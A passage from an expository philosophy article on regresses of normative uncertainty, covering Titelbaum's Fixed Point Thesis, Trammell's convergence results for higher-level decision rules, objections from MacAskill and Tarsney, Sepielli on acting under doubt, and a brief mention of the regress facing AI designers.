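Titelbaum argues that fully rational agents never have false beliefs about rationality. He calls this the *Fixed Point Thesis*: "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." A misprinted timetable can make it rational to believe something false about trains, but on Titelbaum's view misleading evidence never makes it rational to hold a false belief about rationality, at least where one could know the truth without observation. If he is right, the conflict between the true norm and the agent's own view cannot arise for fully rational agents.

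He starts from the *Akratic Principle*, which most philosophers accept. Under this principle, an agent is always irrational if it holds an attitude, such as a belief or an intention, while believing that rationality forbids that attitude in its situation. If an agent's situation requires it to intend to take both boxes, for example, could the agent also rationally believe that rationality forbids this intention?

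1. If it has the belief but not the intention, it lacks something that its situation requires, so it is irrational.
2. If it has both, it violates the Akratic Principle, so it is irrational.
3. It must either have the intention or lack it, so it can't rationally have the belief.

A second argument explains why even expert advice can't justify such mistakes. Suppose rationality always required believing what an authority tells you, and an authority told you that rationality forbids believing anything on someone's word. The rule would then require a belief that, if true, you shouldn't hold, so it needs an exception for advice that contradicts it. Titelbaum shows that it isn't enough for each rule to have an exception only for advice that contradicts that rule, because several rules together can still lead to the forbidden belief.

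He therefore rejects Weatherson's description of Frances. Whatever makes it reasonable for her to believe the professors about lying also makes it reasonable to follow their advice. If rationality still requires her to lie, the grounds for that requirement are also grounds for rejecting their testimony.

An agent could use the Akratic Principle as a test. If it is about to do something it believes is irrational, it knows that something is wrong, though not whether to change the action or the belief. The Fixed Point Thesis is harder to use. It implies that when a convinced causal decision theorist meets a convinced evidential one, the one who judged the arguments correctly should not give way, but each will assume that they are the one who did.

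The thesis also doesn't end the regress as it stands, because it forbids false beliefs but still allows doubt. Tarsney points out that an agent can give a false theory some credence without believing it, as an agent undecided about Newcomb's problem does. To end the regress, the thesis would have to require certainty about every truth of rationality. This resembles the logical omniscience that standard decision theory assumes. Titelbaum thinks that theories of rationality can weaken that assumption but not drop it, because dropping it would also remove their rules of consistency and inference.

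If the requirements of rationality were limited to those obvious enough for a bounded agent to recognize, they would not cover the theories that agents actually doubt. For example, if the correct answer to Newcomb's problem isn't obvious, rationality would require neither one-boxing nor two-boxing.

### Verdicts that converge

An agent might not need to settle its doubts if they mattered less at each higher level. Suppose two rules give an option scores of 10 and 0. At each level above, one rule averages the two scores below with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other averages them with weights of 0.4 and 0.6:

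| Level | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 5.83 | 5.56 |
| Limit | 5.71 | 5.71 |

The gap shrinks to three tenths of its size at every step, so the scores approach a single number, 40/7.

The agent doesn't have to go through infinitely many levels to use this. If both rules give an alternative a score of 5, they disagree at level 1 about which option is better but agree at level 2. All later scores lie between 5.2 and 6.1, so the agent can stop at level 2. If the alternative scores 5.7, the rules first agree at level 5. If it scores 40/7, they disagree at every finite level, but the agent can calculate the limit directly and find that the options tie.

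The example is simplified, since the weights are given. In Philip Trammell's 2021 results, the agent has a credence in each rule, and each rule computes a new score from those credences and the scores at the level below. In one of his cases, an option is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The agent divides its credence equally between a rule that takes the expected score and a more cautious rule that averages the expected score with the worst one. The rules first score the option at 0.5 and 0.25. Applied to those scores, they give 0.375 and 0.3125, and with further repetition both scores converge to 1/3.

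Trammell proves that the scores always converge if the agent gives credence only to rules that meet these conditions:

- There are finitely many rules at each level.
- Each rule scores every option in every situation.
- All the scores are on one numerical scale.
- Each rule *compromises*, which means that when the scores below differ, its own score lies strictly between the lowest and the highest.

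These conditions guarantee convergence only if the agent continues past the finite levels to the infinite ordinals, as in Lipman's construction. Otherwise, the gap between scores might shrink at every finite level without closing. For example, one score could fall from 7 towards 6 while another rises from 4 towards 5. For the scores to converge over the finite levels alone, Trammell also assumes that small changes in the scores below never make a rule's score jump, and that the same rule is correct at every level.

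If the rules don't compromise between the scores from the level below, the scores may not converge. Suppose one rule always takes the lowest score from the level below and another always takes the highest. If the starting scores are 10 and 0, the first rule gives 0 and the second gives 10 at every level after that.

A single uncompromising rule can cause a different problem. Suppose one option has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, while another is certain to be worth 0.0001. The agent has 99% credence in expected value and 1% in a rule that looks only at the worst case. The worst-case rule scores the first option at 0 at every level. Expected value scores it at 0.99, then 0.9801, and so on, losing 1% each time. The scores converge, but from level 917 onwards both rules favour the nearly worthless second option, a verdict that almost nobody would accept.

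MacAskill had given a case in which the verdict alternates between two options forever. One rule averages the scores from the level below, while a cautious rule averages their square roots. Both rules reverse their verdicts at each level, and after MacAskill rescales the scores, the scores mirror those of the level before. Trammell answers that a shared scale doesn't allow each level to be rescaled separately. He also considers the square-root rule incoherent as stated, because its verdicts depend on the units used for the scores. His reply requires a shared scale, which can be hard to find, as the choice between $36 and the coin toss showed.

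Tarsney doubts that reasonable agents meet Trammell's conditions. The rule of following one's favourite theory doesn't compromise between theories, many moral theories give no numerical scores, and an agent with unlimited powers should probably give some credence to infinitely many rules. Trammell concedes that agents may rarely be certain of his assumptions, and an agent that doubts them faces the regress again. Even an agent that accepts them needs a reason to act on the limit, which is another norm it could question.

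### Acting while the doubt remains

Andrew Sepielli distinguishes doubts that an agent is considering from doubts it merely has. He isn't certain enough about the strings of a guitar to bet his life on them, but he can play a chord without hesitating. On a banjo he is conscious of his uncertainty and has to work the chord out. Similarly, an agent can act on a rule that it would doubt if it stopped to think. This explains how people avoid paralysis, but Sepielli admits that a doubt may be important even when nobody is thinking about it. He suggests that acting on an uncertain rule for handling moral doubt is less reckless than acting on an uncertain moral rule, and that acting on an uncertain rule for handling doubt about those higher rules is less reckless still.

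A designer who has to write a rule into a program can't rely on doubts staying out of mind. Robinson (2025) argues in *The AI-design regress* that designers of AI systems face a regress much like this one. If they build in one way of weighing theories, they have chosen it over rivals that other people find just as plausible. If they instead want the limit of all the levels, they need a shared scale and a credence for every rule. Robinson objects that existing strategies for deciding where to stop are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and proposes a new one.
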